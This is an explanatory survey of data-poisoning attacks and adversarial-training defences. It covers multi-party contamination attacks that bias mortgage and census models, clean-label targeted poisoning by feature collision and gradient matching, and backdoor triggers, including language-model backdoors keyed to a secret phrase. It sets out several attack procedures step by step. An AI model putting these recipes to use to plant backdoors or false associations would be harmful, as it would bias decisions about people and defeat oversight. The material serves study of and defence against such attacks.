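# Training-data contamination attacks and adversarial training as a defence

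## What data contamination is and what "adversarial training" can mean

Data contamination, or data poisoning, is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Since then, developers have come to gather training data from people they do not know, through the public web, contractors and users. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it, as a case of poisoning outside the laboratory.

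Adversarial training is one of the defences that researchers have proposed. The term covers several procedures in which the defender simulates an adversary working against the model during training, and the model's parameters change to resist it. These procedures differ a good deal in what the adversary can do.

### How a few examples can change a model

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "approve" or "reject" to a mortgage application, or "stop sign" or "speed limit" to a photograph. In supervised learning, the developer supplies inputs with their correct labels. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong those outputs are. A common choice of loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the model assigns a low probability to the correct label.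 The training program usually reduces the loss by gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which changing each parameter would lower the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats with the next batch.

Nothing in this procedure distinguishes a clean example from a planted one. Thousands of clean examples often fail to outweigh a handful of planted ones, because most of the clean examples have no bearing on what the attacker wants to change. Suppose a simple model scores mortgage applications by adding up one weight for each attribute an applicant has. Of its 10,000 training records, 100 carry a certain attribute, 80 of them labelled "approve" and 20 "reject". The weight on that attribute enters the score of only those 100 records, so the other 9,900 have no direct effect on it. An attacker who adds 100 records with the attribute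 and the label "reject" controls only about 1 per cent of the data, but the records with that attribute now favour rejection by 120 to 80. If the attribute occurs in no clean record, as with a string of characters that the attacker has invented, the attacker's records are the only evidence about it.

Neural networks do not keep one weight per attribute, but a similar logic seems to hold, except that clean data can make the attack stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Homeopathic Learning*, using a simple regression model. Suppose every poisoned example contains both an ordinary task and the attacker's chosen signal. From these examples alone, a model cannot tell which of the two goes with the attacker's behaviour, and regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights, favours the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the signal, rule out the task as the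 explanation, so the model links the behaviour to the signal instead.

### What attackers want

Attackers commonly have one of four goals, which differ in which inputs the model should get wrong and which it should still get right. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) bases its taxonomy on this distinction.

An attacker may contaminate training data to teach a model a false link between an attribute and a label. For example, a bank could contribute records to a shared mortgage model that pair one race with rejection, so that the model learns to reject applicants of that race. The trained model then makes these errors on ordinary records, without anyone altering them. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019) called this a "contamination attack" in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, though it is only one kind of contamination.

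In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make an error on one particular, unaltered input. For example, the attacker may want a malware detector to miss one malicious file but work normally on every other file.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. For example, a language model might refuse dangerous requests unless the user includes a secret phrase. The attacker therefore needs access to the training data and, later, to the finished model's inputs.

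Finally, the attacker may want a general loss of accuracy. Early attackers of this kind sent spam full of words from legitimate mail, so the filter began to block legitimate mail too. Cinà and colleagues illustrate the effect with a straight line that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. The poisoned examples rotate the line until stop signs fall on the wrong side. NIST observes that developers can usually detect this damage by watching the standard performance figures. The other three attacks can leave those figures almost unchanged.

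### What attackers control, and how to measure their success

Few attackers control every part of the training data. An attacker who can change only the labels is limited to label flipping, such as marking stop signs as speed limits. If attackers can change only the inputs, they have to use clean-label poison, which consists of altered training examples whose labels still look correct to a person. This is realistic in malware detection, where anyone may submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software supplies the label. Researchers usually limit such alterations with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. For an image, the budget might allow each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

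Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker can at most send the model queries. Between these extremes, attackers often train a substitute model, make poison that works on it, and count on the poison to work on the real one. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) also distinguishes attackers who know the test data as well from those who know only the training side. This matters in practice because poison made for one photograph may do nothing to another photograph of the same class. An attacker who knows the defence can mount an adaptive attack, one designed to overcome it. A defence must survive adaptive attacks to be worth trusting. According to NIST, the study of evasion, meaning attacks on finished models, has a history of defences that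 did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

The amount of poison in a training set can be stated as a poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls, or as a count, the absolute number of those examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 documents in the training data of language models of several sizes. Those documents contain about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for their model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 per cent for the one with 13 billion. Earlier work had assumed an attacker with a fixed rate, for instance 0.1 per cent. At that rate, the attacker would have to plant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length in the larger model's data. An attack that would be impractical if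 success depended on the rate may therefore be practical if it depends on the count. Even the two figures together are not enough to predict whether an attack will succeed. When Clarke and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images of digits at 500 and added 9,000 clean ones, the backdoor's success rose from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent.

Contamination accuracy measures how well an attack creates a false link. It is the share of test records with the attacker's attribute to which the model gives the attacker's label. If 200 test records have the attribute and the model gives the label to 50 of them, contamination accuracy is 25 per cent. This figure should be compared with a baseline, because a clean model may give some of those records the same label anyway. In the credit-card data that Hayes and Ohrimenko used, contamination accuracy was 11 per cent before any contamination.

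The attack success rate measures how well targeted poisoning or a backdoor works. It is the share of trials, or of triggered inputs, that produce the attacker's intended output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered test data. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs both to be high. Souly and colleagues also measure the backdoor's precision with near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different trigger on which the model still behaves normally. When the attacker wants a general loss of accuracy, the fall in clean accuracy measures the attack's success.

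### The min-max idea

Much of adversarial training takes the form of a min-max problem. One side chooses its move to make a loss as large as possible, and the other chooses the model's parameters to make that largest loss as small as possible. Problems of this form have a long history in statistics, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trace back to Abraham Wald. Their own subject was evasion. In an evasion attack the training data is honest, and the attacker makes a small change to an input of the finished model, often too small for a person to notice, that causes a wrong label. To prepare a model for such inputs, they minimise the following quantity:

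$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an input and y is its correct label. 𝒟 is the distribution these pairs come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The symbol δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the adversary may make, such as those that move no pixel by more than ε. L is the loss of the model with parameters θ on the altered input x + δ with correct label y. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change that raises the loss most for each example, and the outer part chooses the parameters that give the lowest average loss under those changes.

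Nobody can solve either half exactly for a neural network, so practitioners approximate both with gradient steps. To find a bad change, the program starts from a random point near the image and computes, for every pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss. It shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction. If a pixel is then more than ε from its original value, the program moves it back to the limit. It repeats this process several times; on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with ε equal to 8. This routine is called projected gradient descent, and the "projection" is the move back to the limit. The program then makes one ordinary training update to the parameters, using the altered image with its original label, and moves on to the next batch.

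This last update may not improve the model against the worst change, because the worst change shifts when the parameters do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, guarantees an improvement if the function is smooth and the program has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on altered inputs fell steadily during training.

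A very low value of this objective guarantees that hardly any change in S can fool the model on data from 𝒟. The guarantee does not extend to changes outside S. It also depends on the examples and their labels being correct, and a poisoning attacker corrupts these.

### Procedures that share the name

Two of the main senses of "adversarial training" go back to papers that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues released in 2014, which may explain some of the confusion. In one, they trained two networks against each other, one producing imitation data and the other learning to tell it from real data. In another, they trained classifiers on deliberately perturbed inputs.

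Adversarial training against a source predictor comes from earlier work that trained two networks against each other. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, used this approach to make a classifier's outputs independent of an unwanted variable. For Hayes and Ohrimenko, that variable was who supplied each record. A second network learns to predict the supplier from the classifier's outputs, while the classifier is trained both to label records correctly and to make that prediction fail.

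In image classification, "adversarial training" normally means training on perturbed inputs, as in the formula above. Its original purpose was to resist evasion. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses it instead against attackers who have slightly altered the training images to lower the model's accuracy.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) introduced adversarial training on simulated poisons. The defender splits each batch in two and treats one part as stand-in targets. The defender then uses a known poisoning attack to alter the other part, aiming to make the model mislabel those targets, and trains the model on both parts with their original labels.

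Adversarial training for classifiers aims to keep the model's answer the same when the input changes slightly. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) contrasts this with work on the safety of language models, which treats prompts mainly as triggers for undesirable responses. For language models, the defender searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. Since words do not vary continuously, many methods perturb the numerical vectors that represent them, including the method Zhang and Birrell (2026) propose in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) studies latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output.

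Evidence that one of these procedures works is not evidence that another does. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), training generally strengthens a text model against the types of attack it included. The protection can be narrow even within a single procedure. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on changes found in one large gradient step, the networks showed no robustness to changes found in several smaller steps. The gaps between procedures are wider. A source predictor has nothing to predict if all the data came from one anonymous scrape of the web. Training on perturbed inputs keeps the labels in the training set, so it does not correct flipped ones. A search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour may never find the attacker's secret phrase. NIST lists adversarial training among the most promising defences against evasion. Against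 targeted poisoning, it names other measures, including control over who can access the data, checks on the data and its origin, and differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any single example.

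## Planting a false association in data that several parties pool

Hospitals, banks and government agencies often hold too few records to train a good model alone, and privacy rules or competition may stop them from sharing those records with one another. Hayes and Ohrimenko studied a service that lets such organisations train a model together anyway. In the contamination attack they describe, one dishonest member biases the resulting model.

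### The setting and the release rule

The service has up to about twenty members. Each member sends a central server its training records and a separate validation set for testing the finished model. No member sees another's data. The server can run the training inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps the data encrypted in memory and proves to outsiders which program it is running. The members read that program beforehand to make sure it contains no backdoor. They can therefore trust the computation, but nobody checks whether the records are true.

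Planted associations are harder to defend against when only a few parties pool their data. With thousands of contributors, such as the users of an email service, a developer can limit each person's influence with little loss, because no one person's data should change the model much. Ten banks want each other's data because they expect it to change the model, so limiting each bank's influence would remove some of the benefit of pooling.

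A release rule gives the members some protection. The server trains one joint model on everyone's records and, for each member, a local model on that member's records alone. It tests both on the member's validation set and gives that member the joint model only if it makes fewer errors than the local one. If one member sends records with random labels to ruin the joint model, a competitor whose local model is now better receives that local model and is no worse off than if it had stayed out.

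This rule counts all errors together, so it can miss errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose a bank's local model is wrong about 20 per cent of applicants and a clean joint model about 16 per cent. One group makes up 5 per cent of applicants, and an attacker causes the joint model to wrongly refuse a further 40 per cent of that group. The joint model's error rises by two percentage points, to 18 per cent, which is still lower than the local model's, so the server releases the joint model.

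In Hayes and Ohrimenko's mortgage example, the malicious bank has a commercial motive. Other banks that use the joint model turn away more applicants with the targeted attribute, and some of those applicants may go to the malicious bank instead. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023) treats this motive more generally. It assumes that a firm gains when its own model is good and when its rivals' models are bad, and shows that under this assumption firms often do best by strongly manipulating what they contribute.

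### How the attacker prepares the data

The attacker can alter only the data it sends. It does not need to know the other members' records or the model's parameters. It chooses one or more attribute values, a label to link them to, and a budget, which is the number of records it will alter. A larger budget makes the attack stronger but easier to detect. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. It goes through its own training records and finds those that already have the chosen label. In each of them it overwrites the chosen attributes with the chosen values and leaves the label alone.
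2. If some of the budget remains, it turns to records with other labels. It overwrites the attributes in the same way and also changes the label to the chosen one.
3. It stops when it has used up the budget, and sends the altered set to the server.

With text, the attacker adds a word to a document instead of overwriting an attribute.

A bank that wanted to link a race to refusal would start with applicants it had refused and change their recorded race. It would falsify both the race and the outcome of approved applicants only after it ran out of refused ones. In the refused applicants' records, only race is false, so the model learns nothing false from them about income or debt. This probably helps the joint model stay accurate enough for release.

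The procedure is simple, and a stronger one may exist. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2018, which also published the reviews. One reviewer suggested that an attacker could use optimisation to search for the most effective attributes and labels. Another thought the release rule was the most interesting feature, since the attacker has to get a biased model past a test that compares it with a clean one.

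Contamination accuracy, the share of test records with the attacker's attributes that the model gives the attacker's label, has the following formula for a set X of test records:

$$\frac{\left|\{x\in X:\ f_*(x)=l_r,\ x_1=a_1,\ \dots,\ x_{k'}=a_{k'}\}\right|}{\left|\{x\in X:\ x_1=a_1,\ \dots,\ x_{k'}=a_{k'}\}\right|}$$

Here f∗ is the joint model, l_r is the attacker's label, and a₁ to a_k′ are the values the attacker chose for the attributes x₁ to x_k′.

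### What the attack achieved

Hayes and Ohrimenko tried the attack on three public datasets and divided each among ten parties, at most one of them malicious. Adult contains census records, and the model had to predict a person's level of education in four bands. Credit Card contains records of bank customers, some of whom defaulted on a payment. Each of these two datasets supplied 20,000 training records, or 2,000 per party. News20 contains postings from 20 internet discussion groups, and the model had to predict the topic. Its training pool held 10,747 postings, about 1,075 per party. The models were small neural networks, and the figures below are averages over 50 runs, each with a new random division of the data.

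| Dataset | False link | Contamination accuracy, clean pool | Contamination accuracy, 5% of pool contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race "Black" and low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit Card | Single men and default | 11% | 23% |
| News20 | The word "Computer" and baseball | 0% | 37% |
| News20 | The word "BMW" and baseball | 0% | 38% |

The joint model remained more accurate than the local models throughout, so the server would have released it to every member. The difference in accuracy shrank as the contamination grew. An attack that linked the same race to high education worked about as well. Even so, the contaminated model did not assign the attacker's label to most records with the attribute. In Adult, it placed 22 per cent of Black people in the lowest band.

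The five per cent contamination rate is a share of the whole pool. For the Adult dataset, this is 1,000 of 20,000 records. Each party holds only 2,000, so the attacker had to falsify half of the records it sent. Because the server merges the data before training, the attack works equally well if two colluding parties falsify 500 records each, which is harder to notice when inspecting the parties one by one.

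*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) proves a general result about these two shares. If an attacker controls k of m parties and can replace a share p of what each of them sends, it can raise the average error on an example of its choice by at least some constant times p × k/m. For the Adult attack, that product is 0.5 × 1/10, or 0.05, the same 5 per cent as before. The theorem holds for any learning method, and if the honest labels contain no noise, the attacker does not need wrong ones. But the guaranteed increase is very small, roughly half the product times the variance of the error. If a clean model mislabels the example in one training run out of ten, the variance is 0.09 and the guaranteed increase is about 0.2 of a percentage point. If the clean model never mislabels the example, the guaranteed increase is zero. The large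 effects in the table come from the particular way the attacker chose its records.

### Three simple checks and where they stop working

Hayes and Ohrimenko tried three ways for the server or the members to notice contamination.

One check was to measure the model's precision on each label. Precision is the share of records the model assigns to a label that actually belong to it. When 10 per cent of the Adult pool was contaminated, precision was visibly lower on the "low education" label than on the others. The difference shrank when fewer records were contaminated. On News20, precision varied so much among the 20 topics that the check was unreliable even as a warning. Where the check works, it reveals which label is under attack but not which attribute.

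Another method uses a chi-square test to check whether an attribute is distributed differently in the records of each pair of parties. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets of records came from the same distribution. When the attacker had altered 1 per cent of its own records in Adult, the p-values were between 0.30 and 0.40, whether or not the pair included the attacker. When it had altered more than 5 per cent, the p-values for pairs that included it were far below 0.05. The high values mean that the test found no difference between the parties, and the low values mean that it found one. The paper reverses this interpretation, saying that the high values reject independence and the low ones confirm it.

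These percentages refer to the attacker's own 2,000 records. Five per cent is 100 records, whereas the attack that reached 22 per cent contamination accuracy needed 1,000, so the test was easily sensitive enough to catch that attack. Its weakness is its assumptions. Honest hospitals in different cities have different patients, so a low p-value would often point to an honest party. The server also has to know which attribute to test, or have few enough to test them all. In text, most words occur too rarely for the test to be useful.

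An attacker who expected such a test could avoid it. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, describe poisoning that links two features without changing how often either occurs. In the mortgage case, the attacker would take an approved applicant who has the attribute and a refused applicant who lacks it, and swap the attribute between them. The data would then have one more refused applicant with the attribute and one more approved applicant without it, but the same number of refusals and the same number of people with the attribute. A test on the attribute alone would find nothing. To detect the change, the server would have to count combinations of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Mohus and colleagues tested the method on image generators, so how well it would work on a mortgage classifier is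 an open question. A classifier may also be easier to check, because the server could check only the pairs that include the label.

In the last check, the server trains a model on the data from all parties but one and tests it on the records of the party left out. If those records contain false links, a model trained on honest data should do badly on them. Hayes and Ohrimenko found a negligible difference between the attacker's results and the victims' when roughly 1 to 8 per cent of the training set was contaminated. By the paper's definitions, the training set is the pooled data, so an attacker could falsify up to 80 per cent of its records and still pass. That seems hard to believe, and the range of 1 to 8 per cent may refer to the attacker's own set. The check also takes a lot of computation, because it requires a new model for every party.

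Collusion also makes it harder to trace an error by removing one party at a time. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) examines an earlier tool that starts from a reported error and removes each party's influence from the model in turn to find the party whose removal corrects the error. The paper shows that this can fail if just two parties hold copies of the same poison, because either copy is enough to sustain the error. The paper's own tool compares the direction in which each party's records pushed the model's parameters with the direction that would produce the error, and ranks the parties by how closely the two match. It was effective against ten different attacks. But someone must first report an error, and an applicant may never learn that a bank refused them by mistake.

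### Comparing the parties before merging their data

*FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) compares the parties' datasets more thoroughly, and its algorithm comes with a guarantee. Before merging any datasets, the algorithm scores every pair by adding three measures: the largest difference in error rate that any classifier of the chosen type could show between the two datasets, the largest such difference in unfairness, and the difference in the share of people who belong to the protected group. Honest datasets should resemble each other, so if more than half of the parties are honest, each honest dataset has low scores against a majority, while a harmful dataset has high scores against all the honest ones. The algorithm keeps the datasets that resemble a majority and drops the rest.

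This procedure protects both accuracy and fairness against any manipulation if there is enough data and fewer than half of the parties are corrupt. A manipulation small enough to pass the filter is too small to do much harm. Iofinova and colleagues point out that no method can give such a guarantee if it is applied only after the data have been merged, when nobody can tell which records came from which party.

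The procedure would probably have caught the Adult attacker, who wrote one race into hundreds of extra records, which changed that group's share. But it has some of the chi-square test's weaknesses. The server must know which attribute to protect, which rules out cases such as "BMW" and baseball. The guarantee also weakens as the honest parties' data become less alike.

### Secure training does not make the data honest

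Much of the later work concerns secure multi-party computation. The parties split their data into encrypted shares and send them to several servers, which train the model together though none of them can read the data. This protects privacy but also hides poisoned data. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) poisoned the data of one of the 20 data owners in such a system. A backdoor then worked every time, and an attack on particular test examples succeeded in more than 83 per cent of cases.

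One defence is to keep the data separate. Each owner trains a model on its own records, the servers discard models that do badly on a joint validation set, and the remaining models vote on each prediction. If 20 banks took part, a dishonest one would have only one vote, however many records it had falsified. In a test on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the backdoor never worked when up to nine of 20 owners had poisoned data. Voting protects less well when the honest models disagree. In a test with pictures of clothing and ten owners, one owner with poisoned data still changed the answer on 32 per cent of the examples the models were least certain about. The owners also lose some of the benefit of pooling. On small colour photographs, the vote was right 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for one model trained on all the data.

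Other attackers interfere with the computation rather than the data. Many secure training systems assume that every participant follows the protocol, because being caught cheating would damage a participant's reputation. Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, showed that a participant can harm the model by adding errors to the multiplications it helps to carry out. In one simulation, five parties each held 1,000 census records from a different US state, and the attacker tampered with the training steps that used California's records. The neural network's accuracy on Californians fell from 72.4 to 65.2 per cent, while its average accuracy on the other four states fell only from 73.7 to 71.0 per cent. This attacker has to know which records come from California, and a check on accuracy could reveal the damage.

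The trusted processor in Hayes and Ohrimenko's setting would detect such tampering. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) recommends training on trusted hardware as a simpler alternative to federated learning, in which members keep their data and send only changes to the model. It notes that federated learning ensures the integrity of neither the data nor the computation. Trusted hardware ensures the integrity of the computation, but the model will still be trained on any records a bank has made up.

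Members may also poison a pool to learn about other members' data. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues found in *Truth Serum* (2022) that poisoning less than 0.1 per cent of the training data could make attacks 10 to 100 times more effective at inferring private facts about other parties' records. In *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021), an attacker poisons a model that predicts income, then uses its answers to work out the proportions of race and gender in the training data. Such an attacker does not need to bias the model against anyone, so a check for unfairness could easily miss the attack.

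### Later attacks on fairness

Hayes and Ohrimenko's attacker picks an attribute and a label. More recent attackers aim directly at a measure of unfairness, usually the gap between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable prediction. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, show how far this can go with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies frequencies. Write S for a person's group and Y for the label, both either 0 or 1. To decide whether a person in group s should get the label s or the other one, the classifier computes

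$$\frac{P(Y=s)}{P(Y=1-s)}\times\frac{P(S=s\mid Y=s)}{P(S=s\mid Y=1-s)}\times\prod_i\frac{P(X_i=x_i\mid Y=s)}{P(X_i=x_i\mid Y=1-s)}$$

and chooses s if the result is above 1. The attacker adds records whose label always equals their group, in numbers that make the two labels equally common, and fills in the other attributes X at random. As these records accumulate, the first fraction equals 1 and the product at the end approaches 1, because the other attributes no longer say anything about the label. The fraction in the middle grows without limit. In the end the classifier goes by group alone.

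That proof allows the attacker unlimited records. For a practical attack, Chan and Tong train a substitute model, find real people whose predicted outcome goes against the intended pattern, and add copies of them with the label changed to fit the pattern. With as many poisoned records as clean ones, the gap between men and women in a logistic regression model of German credit data widened by 78 percentage points. But the model's accuracy fell by 23.5 points, and the loss ranged from 4 to 42 points across all combinations of dataset and model. Under a release rule like Hayes and Ohrimenko's, many of these models would probably perform worse than a local one and never reach the victims. One bank among ten also could not supply that many poisoned records.

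In federated learning, an attacker can control this trade-off more finely. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a malicious member minimises the ordinary loss minus a multiple of the gap between groups, so its update makes the model both better at the task and more unfair. On the Adult data, when the server simply averaged everyone's updates, one malicious member widened the gap from 0.37 to 0.44 and two widened it to 0.50, without lowering accuracy. When the members' data differed by group, however, a single malicious member lowered accuracy from 72 to 60 per cent, which the others would surely notice.

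Rules that discount unusual updates reduced the effect in some cases but did not prevent it. FairFed, which gives less weight to members whose updates make the model less fair, hardly helped. FairTrade, in which the members themselves train for fairness, kept the gap below 0.09 even with two attackers. *Fairis* (2026) proposes a method for combining updates that limits each member's influence, and describes it as the first method designed specifically to resist attacks on fairness.

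Hayes and Ohrimenko wanted a defence that works without knowing which attribute and label the attacker linked, or which party is the attacker. They trained the joint model against a second network, which is trained to predict which party supplied each record.

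## Poisoning an image classifier for one chosen input or a hidden trigger

In targeted poisoning, an attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants it to misclassify inputs that contain a hidden trigger. Both aims are narrower than that of a bank that plants a false link in a shared model to cause errors across a whole group of ordinary applicants. Researchers developed the main methods for both attacks on image classifiers between 2017 and 2020, often altering less than 1 per cent of the training images.

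### Targeted poisoning as a two-level problem

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular suitcase as safe. The attacker makes small changes to training scans of bags that really are safe and leaves their labels alone, choosing the changes so that a model trained on these scans also classifies the suitcase as safe. If the attacker could choose labels, adding a scan of the suitcase labelled "safe" would be enough, but a person checking the training set might notice the wrong label.

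As an optimisation problem, this has two levels:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(\theta(\delta),\,x_t,\,y_a\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here x_t is the target, the input that the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and y_a is the wrong label. The training set has N examples with inputs x_i and labels y_i, and δ_i is the change to input i. This change is nonzero only for the P examples that the attacker controls, and it can't move any pixel by more than ε. The part after "subject to" is the victim's ordinary training, which produces parameters θ(δ) that depend on the poison. In the first part, the attacker picks the poison that minimizes the trained model's loss on the target with the wrong label.

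Nobody can solve this directly for a large neural network, because the attacker would have to trace how each pixel of each poison affects the finished model through every step of training. MetaPoison, an earlier attack, simulated only a couple of steps ahead, but on 24 models. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it requires 8,893 passes through the training data. Feature collision and gradient matching need much less computation because they do not simulate training at all.

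### Feature collision

All the layers of an image classifier except the last turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer draws boundaries between classes in the space of those numbers. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, make a poison that looks to a person like one class but has nearly the same features as a target from another. They start from a base image b, taken from the class that the model should wrongly assign to the target, and compute

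$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|f(x)-f(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

where f(x) is the features of image x. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's. The second keeps its pixels close to the base image, and β sets the balance between the two. The program alternates between them. It takes a gradient step that brings the features closer to the target's, then moves each pixel part of the way back to the base image.

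Suppose the base image is a dog and the target is a fish. A person will correctly label the poison as a dog. During training, the last layer has to put the poison on the dog side of its boundary. Because the fish lies at almost the same point, it tends to end up on the dog side too. The fish is not in the training set, so training has no example of it to correct the error.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this by training only a new last layer of a network, with the earlier layers fixed, on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. One poisoned image was enough in each of 1,099 trials, all with different targets, and accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. They point out that this task was unusually easy to attack because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, including the poison, so it could always fit the poison exactly.

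A single poison failed when the victim retrained every layer, because the early layers changed until the poison's features looked like those of its own class again, while the target's features stayed where they were. To stop the network from separating the two, Shafahi and colleagues laid a copy of the target, at 30 per cent opacity, over many different base images. With 50 such poisons, or 0.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, the network classified a bird as a dog in about 60 per cent of trials. The attack worked better on unusual targets, succeeding on 70 per cent of the aeroplanes that the clean model was least sure of, compared with 53 per cent of randomly chosen ones.

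The attack exploits a side effect of adversarial training. A clean network would mistake the poison for a fish, so the poison is the same kind of input that an evasion attacker would make. Training on it with its correct label, as a defender does in adversarial training, makes the network more robust to such inputs but also causes it to misclassify the real, unaltered fish.

### Gradient matching

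Gradient matching works on the training updates instead of the features. If the victim trained on the target with the wrong label, each update would push the parameters in a certain direction. Geiping and colleagues alter the poisons so that training on them, with their correct labels, pushes the parameters in nearly the same direction:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x_t,\,y_a)}_{g_t}\;\approx\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)}_{g_p}$$

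The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of numbers that tells the training program how to change each parameter. Gradients vary greatly in size over the course of training, so the attack matches only their direction, by minimising

$$1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

This quantity is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The attacker proceeds as follows:

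1. Train a clean model, or download one, and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Choose P training images that already have the label y_a, and add a small random change to each.
3. Shift, crop or flip the images at random, as the victim's training program might. Compute the mismatch, adjust the pixels to reduce it, and cut every change back to the limit ε. Repeat this 250 times.
4. Start again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the poisons with the smallest mismatch.

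Geiping and colleagues explain why this can work by proving that every step the victim takes also lowers the loss on the target with the wrong label, provided the two gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough. The attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of parameters, but the proof requires alignment for nearly every set that occurs during training. They therefore measured the alignment during training on poisoned data and found that it stayed positive throughout.

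They then compared the attack with others on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1 per cent of the training images and training each victim model from scratch. The table shows how often the model gave the target the attacker's label, across ten targets with eight newly trained networks each. ResNet-18 is a standard 18-layer network.

| Attack | Six-layer network, ε = 32 | ResNet-18, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
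| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Surrounding the target in feature space | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

Feature collision almost never worked on the deeper network, probably because a network that starts from random parameters has no fixed features for the attacker to aim at. Gradient matching also worked on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Poisoning 0.05 per cent of the images, with no pixel changed by more than 8, succeeded in 80 per cent of trials. Making the poison took less than four hours on a single graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison.

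### Backdoors with a patch or a blended image

Targeted poisoning affects one image, while a backdoor affects any image to which the attacker can add the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were concerned with customers who pay someone else to train their model, but an attacker who controls only some of the data can do the same thing. The attacker stamps a small pattern on some training images and changes their labels to the one the trigger should produce. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write the stamped image as

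$$\tilde{x}=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t$$

where x is the original image and t is an image that contains the trigger. The mask m is 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The formula therefore keeps the original outside the patch and replaces it inside. A typical trigger is a checkerboard of three by three pixels in one corner. The stamped images show different things, so the pattern is the one reliable clue to their shared label. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, 75 stamped images were enough, which is 0.15 per cent of the training set.

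A person can easily see a checkerboard. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the trigger thinly over the whole image instead:

$$\tilde{x}=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,t$$

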